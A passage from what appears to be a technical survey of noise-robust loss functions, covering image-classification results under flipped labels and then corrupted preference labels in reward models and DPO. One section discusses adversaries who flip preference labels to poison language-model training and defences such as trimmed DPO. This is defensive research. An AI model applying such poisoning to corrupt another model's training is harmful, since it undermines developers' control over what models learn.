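| 20% | 75.3% | 90.4% | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| 40% | 58.5% | 87.3% | 38.0% | 60.4% |
| 60% | 39.2% | 82.3% | 23.3% | 49.7% |
| 80% | 19.0% | 63.8% | 8.0% | 33.0% |

Early stopping cannot explain these gains, and the network is the same within each data set. However, the constant a also makes every gradient smaller, which acts much like a lower learning rate, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the loss's shape.

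The limit on the variation ratio predicts results poorly. With 60% flips and 100 classes, the limit is 66, so the partially Huberised loss satisfies the condition at both τ = 10 and τ = 50, yet Mizrahi and colleagues found no real benefit at either value. With 80% flips and ten classes, τ = 2 also satisfies the condition, but Ye and colleagues obtained only 34.2%. The theorem identifies the best possible prediction, which training may not reach.

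Combining losses helps when there are many classes. Normalised cross-entropy divides the cross-entropy of the given label by the sum of the cross-entropies of all possible labels, which makes the loss symmetric. On its own, it reached only 14.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 60% of labels flipped. Adding it to −log(P + a) raised accuracy from 49.7% to 57.6%.

Hu and Ma address late memorisation with a loss that also depends on the probabilities of the other classes. They argue that when a network memorises a wrong label, it often raises the probabilities of unrelated classes too. One part of their loss therefore compares the labelled class with each other class in turn, using P/(P + Q), where P is the labelled class's probability and Q is the other class's. The other part subtracts a multiple of the losses for all the other labels.

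If that multiple is 1/(K − 1) for K classes, the losses sum to zero over all labels, whatever the original loss was. For cross-entropy, the result is the average score of the other classes minus the score of the labelled class, which is a multiclass version of the unhinged loss. Hu and Ma found that the two parts together did better than either alone in experiments on human-labelled images, and they report that their losses match or beat earlier ones.

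### Naturally mislabelled images

Human annotators confuse similar images, so their errors are harder to overcome than random ones. With human labels, the best combined loss of Wang and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.0% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, their best result was 58.6%, compared with 49.3% for cross-entropy.

The gains on web images depend heavily on how well the baseline was trained. All three groups below used the same 50 WebVision classes and tested on ImageNet images.

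| Experiment | Network | Cross-entropy | Best loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 64.5% | 3.7 |
| Ye and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 65.0% | 68.3% | 3.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 58.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |

Ye and colleagues followed the training settings of Wei and colleagues, but plain cross-entropy gave them higher accuracy than the best loss had given in the earlier experiment. Wang and colleagues took their baseline figure from an earlier paper, and the baseline's low accuracy accounts for much of their larger gain. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images, some mislabelled, their best loss improved on cross-entropy only from 68.1% to 70.1%.

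Methods that change the whole training procedure do better than a new loss alone. DivideMix, from 2020, discards labels that look wrong and treats those images as unlabelled data. Wang and colleagues report that it reached 92.6% accuracy with the human labels for CIFAR-10, and 93.7% when they replaced its cross-entropy with −log(P + a). These figures are from the best epoch, while the 81.4% for a loss alone is from the last epoch, which somewhat exaggerates the gap.

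### Corrupted preferences in language models

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the one an annotator preferred. A reward model gives each response a score. If m is the preferred response's score minus the other's, the usual loss is the logistic loss ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It scores a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under a fixed reference model. The loss is again ℓ(m), so the Lipschitz constant in the score difference is L = 1 for both methods.

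Swapping the two responses changes m to −m and raises the loss by m, because ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = m. If m is linear in the parameters, the swap shifts the gradient by a vector that doesn't depend on the parameters. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses this property to defend against an adversary who can flip a limited number of preferences. It proposes trimmed versions of the DPO loss and bounds how far the fitted parameters can move.

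In experiments on three preference data sets, SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, trimming worked well against attacks on the most influential pairs. A penalty was better at limiting the shift from a targeted attack. The guarantees cover only log-linear models. In a full language model, m is not linear in the weights, so the shift from a flipped pair changes during training.

Random label flips also distort a reward model, even one that can give any response any score. Suppose annotators prefer response A to B, and B to C, each with probability 0.9. On clean data, the logistic loss puts both score gaps at 2.20, which makes the gap between A and C 4.39. With 20% flips, the best gaps for the three pairs, each fitted separately, become 1.05 for A and B, 1.05 for B and C, and 1.34 for A and C. No set of scores can match all three, because the first two gaps have to add up to the third. If all three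 pairs are equally common, the fitted gap is 0.82 between A and B and between B and C. The reward model still ranks the responses correctly, but it greatly understates the differences between them.

Several methods replace the logistic loss. *Conservative DPO* smooths the labels, treating each one as wrong with probability ε. A different correction, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as robust DPO, is

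[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)]/(1 − 2ε).

If the flip rate is exactly ε, the average of this loss over flipped and unflipped labels is ℓ(m), so random flips no longer bias the expected loss. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the formula simplifies to ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε), the logistic loss plus a multiple of the unhinged loss. Smoothing gives ℓ(m) + εm, so the two methods add linear terms of opposite sign to the logistic loss.

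A third option is a symmetric loss that levels off, as in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025). The simplest example is 1 − P, where P = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The table uses ε = 0.1 and pairs whose true preference is certain.

| Loss | L | Size of slope at m = −5 | Best m with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 0.993 | 2.20 |
| Smoothed | 0.9 | 0.893 | 1.52 |
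| Corrected | 1.125 | 1.118 | infinite |
| 1 − P | 0.25 | 0.007 | infinite |

The corrected loss removes the bias that random flips cause, even though it has the largest L in the table. At ε = 0.4, its L would be 3, so each wrong label would pull three times as hard as under the logistic loss. This is a disadvantage if an adversary chooses the flips. The correction also requires knowing the flip rate, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts between 5% and 20% for most human annotation.

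Other methods keep the same loss shape but reduce the weight of suspicious pairs. *PORT* (2026) describes one method that uses a previously trained reward model to filter out pairs, and another that limits the influence of outlying pairs.

However, disagreement between annotators is not always an error. *PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that most of these methods do not explicitly handle pairs with no informative preference. If 55% of annotators prefer one response and 45% the other, minimizing the logistic loss gives a score difference of 0.20, which reflects the near tie. Minimizing the loss 1 − P instead pushes the difference ever larger, as if the preference were certain.
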